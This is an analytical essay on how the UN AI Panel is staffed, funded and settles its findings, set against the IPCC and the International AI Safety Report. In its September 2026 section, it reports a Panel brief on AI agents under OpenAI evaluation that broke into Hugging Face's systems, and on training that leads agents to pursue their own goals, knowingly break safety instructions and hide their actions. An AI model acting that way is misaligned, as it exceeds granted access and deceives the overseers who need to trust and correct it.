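
Guterres told members at their first meeting in March that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The United Nations describes these safeguards as members' duty to disclose and their service in a personal capacity. Officials may well have used the disclosures to turn down some of the 2,600 applicants, which would be a real safeguard. But the UN has not explained how it used them, and neither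 safeguard covers what a member should do when a draft discusses her employer's products.

### Members with company posts

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. According to the United Nations list, they are Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of Salesforce and a professor at Stanford.

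Other members have ties to smaller or non-American companies. Besides Neznamov of Sberbank, they include Román Orús, co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing; Tuka Alhanai, a founding partner of an AI services firm; and Awa Bousso Dramé, who runs CoastGIS. In total, eight members have current company roles. Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski also co-founded companies, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. These details come from biographies of two or three sentences, which do not cover shares, consulting fees or research grants.

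The limit of two members per affiliation does little to restrict industry's overall share of seats. It prevents Google from holding three seats, but two employees from each of 20 AI companies could fill the entire Panel without exceeding the limit.

People who want company scientists on the Panel argue that outsiders cannot examine the most capable systems. Someone who has trained a large model knows what tends to go wrong and which published claims sound implausible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore recommended in 2025 that each working group be allowed up to three experts with ties to industry. The Panel later set up seven working groups, so this limit would have allowed 21 such experts. The Initiative also wanted one advisory council for companies, large and small, and another for civil society.

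By contrast, the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted to exclude people with industry backing from the Panel and to consult companies separately, under clearly defined terms, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*.

The argument from inside knowledge is weaker than it sounds for the present members. None of them works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Tadesse's lab builds applications with governments and charities, which gives him useful knowledge, but not of how developers train frontier models. Employees must also normally keep their company's information confidential. A member who knew from internal data that a published safety test was misleading might not be free to tell the other 39, and might only be able to suggest that they look at the test again.

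Her employer may not welcome even that. Oweke mentions accusations that some of these firms have suppressed unfavourable research by their staff. The best-known case is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 Google told her to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove her name from it, and she left after objecting. She says Google fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned.

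A panel could learn much of what company scientists know by hearing them as witnesses. But witnesses leave before the drafting starts, so they cannot catch mistakes in the text. The panel could largely solve this problem by letting companies comment on drafts in writing and publishing the comments with the authors' replies, as the IPCC already does for all its reviewers.

Excluding people on a company's payroll while ignoring everyone else whom companies fund would also be odd. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that more than half of the AI faculty at four leading North American universities who disclosed their funding had received money from big technology companies. Academics also have their own interests. The preliminary report suggests investment in AI talent, computing and joint doctoral programmes, which could benefit many panel members from universities. Because a whole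 profession cannot be recused, the sensible remedies for interests this common are disclosure and a mix of disciplines.

There seems to be a strong case for publishing the four's interests and keeping them away from passages about their employers, but only a weak case for excluding them. Nickel, for instance, could contribute to a chapter on how models work and leave its comparison of open and closed models to others. Meta has a stake in that comparison because it has released many models that anyone can download.

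### Relying on the developers' own evidence

The companies' influence on the evidence probably matters more than their four seats. Suppose all 40 members estimate how capable a system is, and only the four from large American companies put the figure 20% too high. The average would then be 2% too high. If all 40 instead relied on company research that was 20% too high, the average would be 20% too high, even if no member had ties to a company.

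The Panel warns in its preliminary report that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". But, as Tucker and colleagues objected, the report does not explain how the Panel corrects for this when it uses developers' evidence.

flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a security blog, gives a specific example. The report has a box on the dangerous cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos, a model made by Anthropic. The blog traces its claims about the model to two Anthropic web pages and a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and took part in Anthropic's security programme. It calls this "an entirely closed circle" and describes the evidence as frozen at 7 April 2026, the date of Anthropic's announcements.

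The criticism is partly fair, because two of the three sources came from a company describing its own product. But the Mozilla post dates from May, and Mozilla used the model to look for flaws in its own browser, so it was well placed to know whether they were real. Mozilla is Anthropic's partner but has some independent knowledge, so it is a better source than a press release, though not as good as a laboratory with no connection to Anthropic or Mozilla.

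Tucker and colleagues cite the estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every few months as an example of evidence from developers or groups close to them. This example also needs some care, because the estimate comes from METR, a non-profit research group. METR depends on companies for access to some models, but it does not develop or sell AI systems.

Whether a developer is a good source depends on the claim. The United Nations report cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind when it describes the risk thresholds that developers have set for themselves, and those policies are the best source for that. But a developer has an obvious interest in claims about how well its model performs or how safe it is. The Panel could label each such claim with the kind of source behind it: the developer, a partner, or someone independent with direct access. Readers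 could then decide how much to discount each claim, and they could easily see when a passage relied on developers alone.

Excluding company evidence would make the Panel less biased but much less informed, especially about new models. The direction of the bias also varies, since a developer that wants customers may exaggerate a model's abilities, while one that fears regulation may play down its dangers. Evidence that embarrasses the company publishing it, such as a report of its own model misbehaving in a test, deserves more weight than usual.

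### Who pays for the Panel

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel from "existing resources", at a time when the UN was close to running out of money. When a journalist raised this in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. According to the report's acknowledgements, the Panel could not have done its work without them.

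Tucker and colleagues point out that the report gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from in-kind support. The amounts matter because a panel can risk displeasing a donor who pays 5% of its costs, but not one who pays 80%. The IPCC also relies largely on voluntary contributions from governments, and its budget papers list what each has given.

Members of the UN AI Panel receive no fee, so the donors are not paying anyone to reach a conclusion. They could still influence the Panel indirectly, since their money affects how many meetings it can hold and how many drafters it has. A donor that cared about one topic might offer to pay for a brief on that topic alone. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling the contributions so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. They also see some irony in a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in rich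 countries while relying on money from three rich governments and a technology fortune.

The resolution does not bar AI companies from becoming donors. Paragraph 11 encourages the private sector to contribute and requires only that contributions be public. No developer has donated so far, and a rule against accepting money from companies whose products the Panel assesses would be easy to write now, before any of them offers.

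Tucker and colleagues asked for published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules on recusal, but did not allege capture. Their article also shows how simple disclosure can be. It ends with a note that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. A second note states that Tech Policy Press, the website that published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network, the Panel's donor. That funding evidently did not stop the website from publishing criticism of the Panel.

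### The dispute of September 2026

The argument about conflicts of interest became more pressing once the Panel began to assess a particular company. On 21 September it released its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The immediate lesson was that somebody had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

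Four days later, the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the Panel "has close ties to donors who financed the AI giants they have assessed". The full headline names OpenAI and Anthropic as those companies. In the headline, the UN's acknowledgement has only the word "conflicts" in quotation marks, and the UN does not seem to have published its own statement about the article. If the UN did acknowledge conflicts, it conceded only that some people had interests that might affect their judgement, not that the judgement was wrong.

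The brief does not appear to favour OpenAI or its backers. Microsoft, which employs Tadesse, owns a large stake in OpenAI and would lose from a harsh verdict on it. Google and Meta, which employ Barral and Nickel respectively, compete with OpenAI and might gain. The finding about training methods is uncomfortable for all three companies because they also train AI agents. If their scientists supported it, they did so against their employers' interests, and it deserves a little more trust as a result. The resolution did not require any of the three scientists to step aside.

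Bengio may have the opposite interest. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer kinds of AI, and a finding that current training methods are dangerous strengthens the case for its work. *One Expert, Many Seats*, a newsletter article (Kahl, 2026), examines his roles in Britain. In 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, without competition, citing his position as chair of the international AI safety report. He also joined the advisory board of a research programme that funds a LawZero project he leads. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but asks who checks them as a whole.

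Bengio was warning about these dangers before LawZero existed, so his opinions may be more a cause of his roles than a result of them. In the IPCC's terms, much of this is bias rather than conflict of interest, and the remedy is to have people who disagree with him help write the passages on loss of control. The grants and contracts, however, are ordinary financial interests, and a public declaration would list them all in one place.

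## Who may change the conclusions

Scientists and 195 governments agree on the final wording of the IPCC's summaries together, whereas the UN AI Panel's 40 members settle the wording of their reports alone. When governments created the IPCC in 1988, they already had a small group of independent scientists to advise on climate change, but they chose a body they could control instead.

### Why governments wanted their own climate panel

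In 1985 scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, concluded that the next century could bring more warming than humans had ever experienced. The following year the World Meteorological Organization, the UN Environment Programme and an international federation of scientific unions set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each nominated two of its six members. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes the members' credentials as impeccable and the design as badly flawed. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who sat on the group and later chaired the IPCC, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". It also had no specific mandate and no duty to report to any government, or even to the governing bodies of its three sponsors, and one observer compared its members to private consultants.

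A private foundation eventually paid for two workshops under the group's name in 1987. Participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to 20 to 50 millimetres per decade. Agrawala objects that science could not supply such general thresholds, and that deciding how much change is tolerable is a value judgement. The group was therefore making policy judgements even though it had excluded governments.

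The push for an intergovernmental body came mainly from Washington. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had just helped to secure a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate, so he wrote to the US Secretary of State to urge action. The American agencies that discussed his letter were divided. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach findings were not the work of government officials. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first. An intergovernmental assessment suited all of them because it delayed action but made a later treaty more feasible.

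The World Meteorological Organization's executive council asked for a body like the IPCC in 1987, a year before the hot American summer that people often credit with creating it. The IPCC first met in November 1988. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases last met in 1990, when the IPCC's first report eclipsed the volumes from the group's workshops.

*Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, adds that the United States probably also wanted more control over any decisions to cut emissions. The United States chaired the IPCC's first working group on policy responses, and reportedly used the position to argue that no further action was urgent. Bolin had a better reason for involving governments. He told a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply don't trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated".

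Governments gained influence over the questions the IPCC addressed and over its summaries. In return, scientists gained readers in government who had taken part in the work. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate treaty, told Agrawala that the IPCC had educated many officials and made them readier to negotiate. But Agrawala also found that many people saw the summaries as political documents, which sometimes damaged the summaries' credibility.

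Nobody can know whether governments would have signed a climate treaty without the IPCC. They signed the 1985 ozone convention after much less formal assessments run by scientists. But several influential governments already wanted that convention, and replacing a few chemicals threatened far fewer industries than changing the world's energy supply. Government involvement seems most valuable when action is costly and most governments are still unconvinced.

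### How delegates approve a summary

IPCC (2018) procedures define three levels of endorsement. Governments "accept" the chapters of a report, meaning that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. They "adopt" the longer text of the synthesis report section by section. Only the summary for policymakers needs line-by-line "approval". According to Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, each full volume of the fifth assessment ran to about 2,000 pages and its technical summary to fewer than 100. The summary for policymakers was a third as long as the technical summary, so governments negotiated less than 2% of the text, though it was the part most people would read.

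After the last round of review, government delegates meet some of the authors, and the volume's scientific leaders chair the meeting. Observer organisations may attend, but the only reporters allowed are from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

At an IPCC session, the chair puts a sentence on a screen and asks for comments. A delegate may want a plainer word, another caveat, an example from a different region, or the sentence deleted. The authors explain what the evidence supports and may suggest new wording. If the dispute continues, the chair sends the interested delegates and some authors to a smaller group, which brings back a compromise. The sentence passes when nobody in the full meeting objects. If the session cannot agree, IPCC rules allow it to record the differing views, but chairs try hard to avoid this, so one stubborn delegation can hold up a sentence for hours.

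The authors can refuse any change that would make the summary contradict the chapters. But they have much less power to prevent deletions, because removing a true statement does not make the remaining ones false. Line-by-line approval therefore protects readers much better against false statements than against omissions.

Governments cannot rewrite the chapters. According to the IPCC (2024), once governments have accepted a volume, its authors may make only minor editorial corrections and changes needed for consistency with the approved summary, and they must list the latter in writing. Because the summary must already agree with the chapters' findings, most of these changes should concern terms and numbers that delegates asked the authors to clarify.

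A dispute from September 2013 shows how authors can win. The volume on physical science included the idea of a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. The idea relies on a nearly straight-line relationship between total emissions and temperature. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea spread, large developing countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage. They complained that a figure showing the relationship focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. The authors had learned from review comments and rumours to expect opposition, and had made sure they could support every sentence in the chapter. The passage was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved, but the figure stayed in.

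Approval also favours governments that can afford to stay. In *IPCC*, written for the Third World Network, Bomzan (2022) reports that delegates spent two weeks in February 2022 on the 35-page summary of the volume on impacts, with long disputes over "losses and damages" and over reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. The March 2023 session on the synthesis report ended 49 hours late, and IISD mentions concerns about a "lack of inclusivity". A large delegation can work in shifts and change its flights, but a lone delegate from a small island state may have to leave before the most contested sentences come up.

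### How much the wording changes

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, followed one such summary through all its drafts. They found that authors made most of the revisions before delegates met to approve it, partly in response to governments' written comments. These revisions mainly improved clarity and scientific rigour, while changes made during the approval session had more to do with policy relevance, fuller sets of examples and nuances of expert judgement.

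The four researchers also tested how easy the summaries were to read. On several standard measures, IPCC summaries were as readable as professionally edited summaries of other assessments. Government review made some of them easier to read, but not others. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, the process often left summaries a bit longer but clearer than their first drafts. Christopher Field, one of the four, called approval "a little jewel" because scientists can try out their explanations on the people who will use them.

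Field had co-chaired the IPCC volume on impacts, so he was partly judging his own work. More importantly, readability measures cannot detect a missing finding, and a summary may become clearer because a difficult paragraph was removed. The study is good evidence that delegates don't ruin the prose, and that anyone looking for government influence should start well before the final week. It doesn't show how often governments remove something readers needed.

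*How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, from the environmental news site EcoWatch, is more critical of the March 2023 session. Relying on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account, it concludes that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened the message. Some of their changes may have done so, but softer wording is sometimes more accurate, and only a comparison with the chapters can show whether it is in a given case.

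### The deletions of 2014

The clearest case of lost content is the summary of the 2014 volume on cutting emissions. Its authors had sorted countries into income groups to show where emissions were growing. Much of the recent growth came from upper-middle-income countries, including China. When delegates met in Berlin that April, several developing countries objected to the grouping. The 1992 climate treaty divides countries differently, into a list of developed countries with heavier duties and everyone else, and governments were by then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Figures that singled out upper-middle-income countries could have helped those who wanted to end the old division. Delegates and authors could not agree on a grouping, so the material on country groups came out of the summary. It remained in the technical summary and the chapters.

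Contributors to the volume disagreed over what this meant. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi, writing in Science, regretted the loss of information that policymakers needed. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued in the same issue that any way of grouping countries has political implications, which scientists should consider before drawing the figure.

Delegates at the same meeting also cut a passage on international climate agreements. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter, complained to the IPCC's leaders that almost 75% of the text had gone, and that one or two countries had sometimes been enough to remove an example. Many of the delegates who discussed the passage also negotiated climate agreements for their governments, so they were editing an assessment of their own work. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*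 (Tol, 2022) summarises the deleted material. Economists had predicted since the early 1990s that sovereign states would struggle to agree on binding cuts, because each country gains from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own. In December 2014, eight months after the Berlin meeting, governments abandoned binding targets and let each country set its own target.

Governments objected to both the carbon budget and the grouping of countries by income, but only the carbon budget survived. Scientists could defend the budget by answering that emissions and temperature are related whatever anyone thinks of the relationship, but they could not say that grouping countries by region, or by the treaty's list, would be false. Line-by-line approval seems to threaten findings most when scientists had several reasonable ways to present them, which is true of most findings about which countries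 or policies have done well.

### Ownership and Tol's alternative

Defenders of approval argue that it is worth these losses because governments cannot easily disown what they have approved. If a minister calls a finding alarmist, opponents can point out that the minister's government agreed to the sentence. Mach similarly argues that discussing every sentence "builds ownership of the science" among researchers and governments. Negotiators can then start from an agreed account of the problem.

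Approving a report's summary makes it awkward for a government to deny the findings, but does little to make it act on them. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait prevented a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report. They mostly avoided attacking its findings, which is some evidence for those who defend government approval.

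Tol, an economist who has worked on several IPCC reports, thinks the drawbacks of government involvement have become too great. He argues that governments tolerate warnings about their future plans but not evidence that their past policies failed, and that this evidence is accumulating. One study he cites found that 70% of households that bought a subsidised electric car would have bought one without the subsidy. A government can blame others for rising global emissions, but a finding that a subsidy failed implicates the ministry that paid for it.

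Tol would keep the IPCC and the role of governments in it, but he proposes moving each country's seat from its environment or foreign ministry to its department of higher education, its research funding agency or its national academy of science. He argues that these bodies would care more about academic rigour and would nominate authors for their scholarship. He accepts that an entirely academic panel would lose political support. He thinks the IPCC had to win governments over in its early years and has now done so.

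Tol's own examples support only part of this. Delegates made the 2014 cut, and different delegates might have behaved differently. But he also complains that the chapters of the sixth assessment largely ignored statistical studies of what past climate policies had cost. Governments do not edit chapters, so the authors must have left those studies out, whether because they feared a fight, came from other disciplines or disagreed about what mattered. Tol attributes another gap to the IPCC's structure, in which studies that weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided fit neither the volume on impacts nor the one on emissions cuts. He suggests adding chapters for them to the synthesis report, which governments could do without giving up any seats.

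The proposal also risks bringing back the weakness of the Advisory Group. If an academy approves a summary, the foreign ministry can say that it never agreed to it. In countries where the state controls the academy, little would change except the delegate's affiliation. Tol's plan would probably produce franker summaries, but fewer governments would feel bound by them. That might be a worthwhile trade-off for evaluating a subsidy, which a national parliament can debate without other countries' consent. It looks worse for findings that 195 governments need as a common starting point for negotiations.

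### The 2025 negotiation over the AI Panel

Governments faced the same choice when they designed the UN AI Panel. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) brought together the consultations held in January and February 2025. Costa Rica and Spain then led the drafting, which produced six versions of the text between March and August.

| Version (2025) | Who chooses the experts | How governments can address the Panel |
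|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 lead experts, and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Through the advisers they elect, who contribute to reports |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them nominated and elected by governments | A "Plenary on AI" that meets twice a year and gives the Panel input |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Assembly appoints 40 people from the Secretary-General's list | One dialogue a year in the Assembly |
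| Third revision | The same, with at most two per nationality | Up to two dialogues a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but with no mention of governments' nominations and a limit per affiliation instead of nationality | Up to two dialogues a year |
| Resolution, 26 August | The same, with governments' nominations restored and both limits | Up to two dialogues a year |

Under the zero draft, as summarised in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the 20 lead experts would have overseen everything the Panel published. The Assembly would have divided the 40 advisers' seats equally among the UN's regional groups, according to the text that ICC (2025), an international business federation, reproduced with its comments. Advisers would have served in a personal capacity, not as delegates, but governments would have elected them.

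*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) went further and proposed replacing the advisers with a council of 40 member states. Any of these states could have added a dissenting footnote to the annual report, but the experts' wording would have stood unless two-thirds of them, or 27, agreed to change it. This would have reversed the IPCC's rule, under which a sentence needs general agreement to stay in. The proposal's weakness was that the council would also have needed a two-thirds majority to approve the whole report, so 14 states could have blocked it.

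The first revision would have given governments a stronger link to the Panel than any other official draft. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the Plenary on AI would have been a permanent part of the General Assembly, able to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. The Plenary would also have elected half of the committee that chose the experts. The second revision, three weeks later, removed the Plenary, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). It also specified that reports must not prescribe policy, and named independence among the Panel's principles for the first time.

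Developing countries had argued for a link of this kind. Oweke argues in his Council on Foreign Relations article, much as Bolin did in the 1980s, that governments accept an institution more readily when it responds to their priorities and understands their circumstances. Many developing countries also depend on foreign-built AI systems they cannot inspect, so they had reason to want influence over which questions the Panel asked. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly in June 2026, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked about technology transfer, affordable finance and whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations".

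Northern governments opposed the link as a threat to the Panel's independence. They could cite the IPCC, where Oweke himself says approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An annual report on AI also leaves no time for a two-week negotiation over 35 pages. But this principle was easier for northern states to accept, because their perspectives would reach the Panel without a formal link. They have most of the leading laboratories and many of the researchers whose work the Panel cites.

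In 1987 the United States wanted governments involved in the climate assessment, partly to slow things down. In 2025 the main demand for government involvement came from countries that feared being left out. An approval step would have given both kinds of government the same power, so there is good reason to judge such a step by what it allows governments to do rather than by why they ask for it.

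The final text made two concessions to the developing countries. It restored "due consideration" for governments' nominations, which the July draft had dropped, and it lets the UN General Assembly question the co-chairs twice a year instead of once. The northern states won on the larger point, because governments may express views but the Panel need not adopt them. The resolution contains no approval step, and the United Nations confirms that the Panel's findings do not need approval. UN staff provide logistical help, and substantive help when the Panel asks for it, but do not direct the scientific work. Tucker and colleagues still want a firewall between the staff and the scientific work, because the office that coordinates the staff has its own AI policies to promote.

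### How forty members settle a text

According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the Assembly in June that the whole Panel had chosen the themes of its seven working groups, which ranged from advances in AI science to human rights and child safety. Members had ranked the groups they wanted to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule and brought problems to the weekly plenary but had no extra say over the content. After the Madrid meeting in April, the Panel added an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. It met weekly, made urgent editorial decisions and was open to any member.

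This arrangement is more open than that of most committees. The editorial group probably still had more influence than its informal status suggests, because somebody had to choose the final wording before a July deadline and most members had full-time jobs. Any member could attend, but those in Asia or Africa might have had to do so at midnight. Bengio did not explain what happened when the plenary could not agree, or how many objections it took to remove a sentence.

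Ressa told the Assembly that because the members had to agree, the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Requiring agreement can remove a large share of a draft. Suppose each member or government has a 1% chance of objecting to any given sentence, and one objection is enough to remove it. If they object independently, a sentence has about a 67% chance of surviving review by 40 members and about a 14% chance of surviving review by 195 governments. In practice, people object in groups and authors save many sentences by rewording them, so more survive than this suggests. The sentences most likely to be removed are still those on which informed people disagree.

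Ressa's image of the report as a floor is only partly right. Consensus removes reassuring claims as well as alarming ones, so members who think fears about AI are exaggerated also had to give something up. The report would be a floor only if the omitted material were mostly more worrying than what remained, and outsiders cannot check this.

The report also contradicts a literal reading of her claim. Tucker and colleagues quote its statement that "no member endorses every point", which means that at least some points lack unanimous support. Members presumably let through sentences that they disliked but could accept. This is a sensible way to finish a report, and it means that the filter was weaker than a veto. But readers cannot tell which findings all 40 members support and which ones a dozen members only tolerated.

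Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to define consensus, explain how it treats minority positions and present competing views where members disagree. The IPCC has long told its authors to record competing views. Morse and her co-authors suggested that the AI report include all credible positions.

Showing disagreement has drawbacks. Governments and companies that want to delay regulation can quote the dissenters, and a report that gives each side a paragraph may make a split of 38 to 2 look even. The Panel could avoid the second problem by publishing numbers, for example that 31 members judged a risk likely within five years, six judged it unlikely and three thought the evidence too thin. It could leave out the names, so that no member had to explain a vote to an employer or a ministry. This would take little extra time and give governments more information than a deliberately vague sentence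 that everyone had agreed on.

### A chair and writers with full discretion

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, reaches its conclusions differently. The UK government commissioned him to chair it after hosting the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to the government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), published in February 2026. They worked under Bengio and two lead writers, and together they had full discretion over the content.

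More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an expert advisory panel, who gave "technical feedback only". The second edition lists a member nominated by China but none nominated by the United States. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The panel then reviewed a combined draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate, so governments could point out mistakes and argue for changes but could not insist on them.

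This design is fast, and a small team with one person in charge can state an unpopular finding clearly. It also included formal outside review, which the UN AI Panel's preliminary report lacked. But it depends heavily on the chair. Reviewers can point out a blind spot, but he and the writers he leads decide whether to act on the criticism. The British government chose Bengio as chair, and its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the institute he founded. Countries that distrust Britain or Bengio cannot overrule either by vote.

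The nominating governments have not agreed to the findings. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any of these governments. The UK government expected the nominees to share and promote the findings in their own countries, which may lead some ministry officials to read the report. But a minister who dislikes a finding can ignore it without contradicting anything the government has signed.

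IPBES is at the other end of the range, and Oweke describes its arrangements as similar to the IPCC's. The table compares all four bodies.

| Body | Who appoints the writers | Who writes | Who reviews | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | The Bureau, whose members governments elect, mostly from nominees of governments and observer organisations | Volunteer scientists | Outside experts and governments | Governments approve the summary line by line, with authors present, and accept the chapters as a whole |
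| IPBES | An expert panel that governments elect, mostly from governments' nominees | Volunteer scientists and holders of Indigenous and local knowledge | Outside experts and governments | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the chapters as a whole |
| UN AI Panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members | The members themselves; the preliminary report mentions no outside reviewers | The members, by a consensus they have not defined publicly |
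| International AI Safety Report | The UK government commissioned the chair, who leads the writing team | The chair and more than 30 writers | Outside specialists, governments' nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society | The chair and writers |

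## Pressure from governments

Governments that cannot change a panel's wording can still influence its work. They can help choose its leaders, keep their scientists from taking part, withhold funding, delay its reports, or refuse to share data that only they have. These forms of influence matter especially for the UN AI Panel, because governments cannot edit its findings.

### Leadership: the defeat of Robert Watson

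Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric chemist who had worked for NASA and the Clinton White House, became chair of the IPCC in 1997. He spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush became president, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed the White House a memo that included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?"

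The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and published it in April 2002. By then the United States had decided to support another candidate for chair, the Indian engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri. Governments voted by secret ballot in Geneva on 19 April. Pachauri won 76 votes, Watson 49 and José Goldemberg of Brazil 7.

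An oil company passed on a memo asking for Watson's removal, and the US government later withdrew its support for him. Nobody has shown that the request caused the withdrawal. The administration had its own reasons: it had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on cutting emissions in March 2001, and Watson had served its predecessor. The memo also recommended a congressional aide, Harlan Watson, who became the senior US climate negotiator that year. This suggests the White House took the memo seriously, but the White House may simply have had the same people in mind.

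It is also unclear whether American support would have kept Robert Watson as chair. He would have needed at least 14 of Pachauri's 76 votes to finish ahead. The United States might have been able to persuade that many governments. But Pachauri had strong appeal without American help, because he would be the first IPCC chair from a developing country.

The IPCC did not become milder under Pachauri, whom Al Gore, the former US vice-president, had called the "let's drag our feet" candidate. Its 2007 assessment called warming "unequivocal", and Pachauri accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the IPCC, which shared it with Gore that year. A new chair changes little when hundreds of authors write the text. Replacing the authors or advisers has more effect, and a national government can do that quickly, as the US health secretary did with the country's outside vaccine advisers in 2025. Members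 of the UN AI Panel elect their own co-chairs, so governments could not vote Bengio out of that role as they did Watson.

### Participation and money: the American withdrawal

In February 2025 the US government kept its delegation away from an IPCC session in Hangzhou, China. Katherine Calvin, who was NASA's chief scientist and one of the two leaders of the volume on cutting emissions, did not travel. NASA also ended the contract for the staff who supported that volume. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations that he said were contrary to American interests, including the IPCC and IPBES.

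Universities formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC and nominated American authors in the government's place. The American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, ran the alliance's call for nominations. A government's boycott hurts a panel less when other organizations can nominate scientists.

The boycott still did some damage. The IPCC's trust fund pays for authors from developing countries and economies in transition to attend meetings, so American authors have to find travel money elsewhere. The IPCC also lost a major donor, and Table.Media reported in March 2026 that the panel's budget was under significant pressure after the US withdrawal.

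By leaving, the United States also gave up influence, because a government that doesn't attend cannot object to a sentence in a summary. The remaining governments still disagreed, and the Hangzhou session closed more than 30 hours late without a timetable for the next reports, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025). The withdrawal did not remove every American from the IPCC's work, since the panel's interim secretary in October 2026 was Ko Barrett, an American.

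### Timetable: the dispute over the seventh assessment

A panel's findings have less influence on a decision if they are published after it. The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023, and governments soon agreed to publish the final synthesis in 2029. But they failed at six sessions in a row to set dates for the three volumes that come before it. They disagree about whether the volumes should be ready for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that will finish at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Countries are supposed to use the stocktake's results when they set their next emissions targets.

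Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028. They have a precedent, as Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A* that the IPCC's fifth assessment helped inform the temperature goal in the Paris Agreement. If the volumes come later, governments could have to plan their next steps without an agreed view on questions such as how far some warming might be reversible, according to Varadhan (2026) in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*.

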